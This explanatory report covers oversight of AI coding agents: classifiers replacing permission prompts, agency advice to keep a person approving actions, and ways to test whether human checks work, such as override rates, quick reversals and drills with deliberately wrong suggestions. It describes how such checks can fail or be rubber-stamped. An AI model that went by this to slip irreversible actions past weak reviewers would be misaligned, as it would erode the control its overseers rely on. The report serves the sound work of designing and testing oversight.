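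AI developers have been moving away from permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a classifier would replace most of these prompts on several plans, though not yet for large enterprise customers. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In Cursor, many actions are either preapproved commands or run in isolated test environments, and a classifier reviews the rest. Also in August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to keep a person reviewing and approving agents' actions. The agencies and the developers agree that irreversible actions need special treatment, but Anthropic has a model make the first decision, whereas the agencies want a person to make it.

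### Measuring whether the check works

IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. An operator who answers in two seconds can't have opened the payment records, but a one-minute response doesn't show that they did, because they may have been away from the screen. A low override rate, like a high approval rate, proves little by itself.

Quick reversals give a more direct count of near misses. The company could adapt the hospital measure of retracted orders by searching for cases where an operator isolates one instance, soon reconnects it and then isolates a different one. Someone should then ask the operator what happened, the same day if possible, because engineers sometimes isolate suspect instances in turn on purpose. Like the hospital measure, this count misses errors that nobody noticed. It also misses irreversible actions.

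Data on quick reversals also builds up slowly. Suppose an operator takes 100 actions a week, 1% of them are quickly reversed, and a new check halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the company would need about 9,400 actions, split evenly between the old and new checks, which would take nearly two years.

Drills with deliberately wrong suggestions show sooner whether a check works. In these drills, the monitor's screen suggests a healthy instance as the target, and the command is disabled. If operators refuse 27 of 30 wrong suggestions, the true refusal rate probably lies between about 73% and 98%. This range is wide, but it would rule out a check that works only half the time.

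The wrong suggestions should vary in difficulty. One might name an instance with no sign of trouble, another might name the instance that answered the complaints, and a third might name an instance whose display name moved after a restart. The company should score each kind separately, since an operator who catches all of the first kind may miss most of the second. The company should also include correct suggestions, or operators could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

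Frequent drills would overstate everyday performance, because people who expect half of all suggestions to be wrong, as in the experiment on previews, have good reason to stay alert. Operators should know that drills happen but not when, and the company should tell them the result straight away. The company should never run a drill during a real fault, because an operator might dismiss a true alarm as another test.
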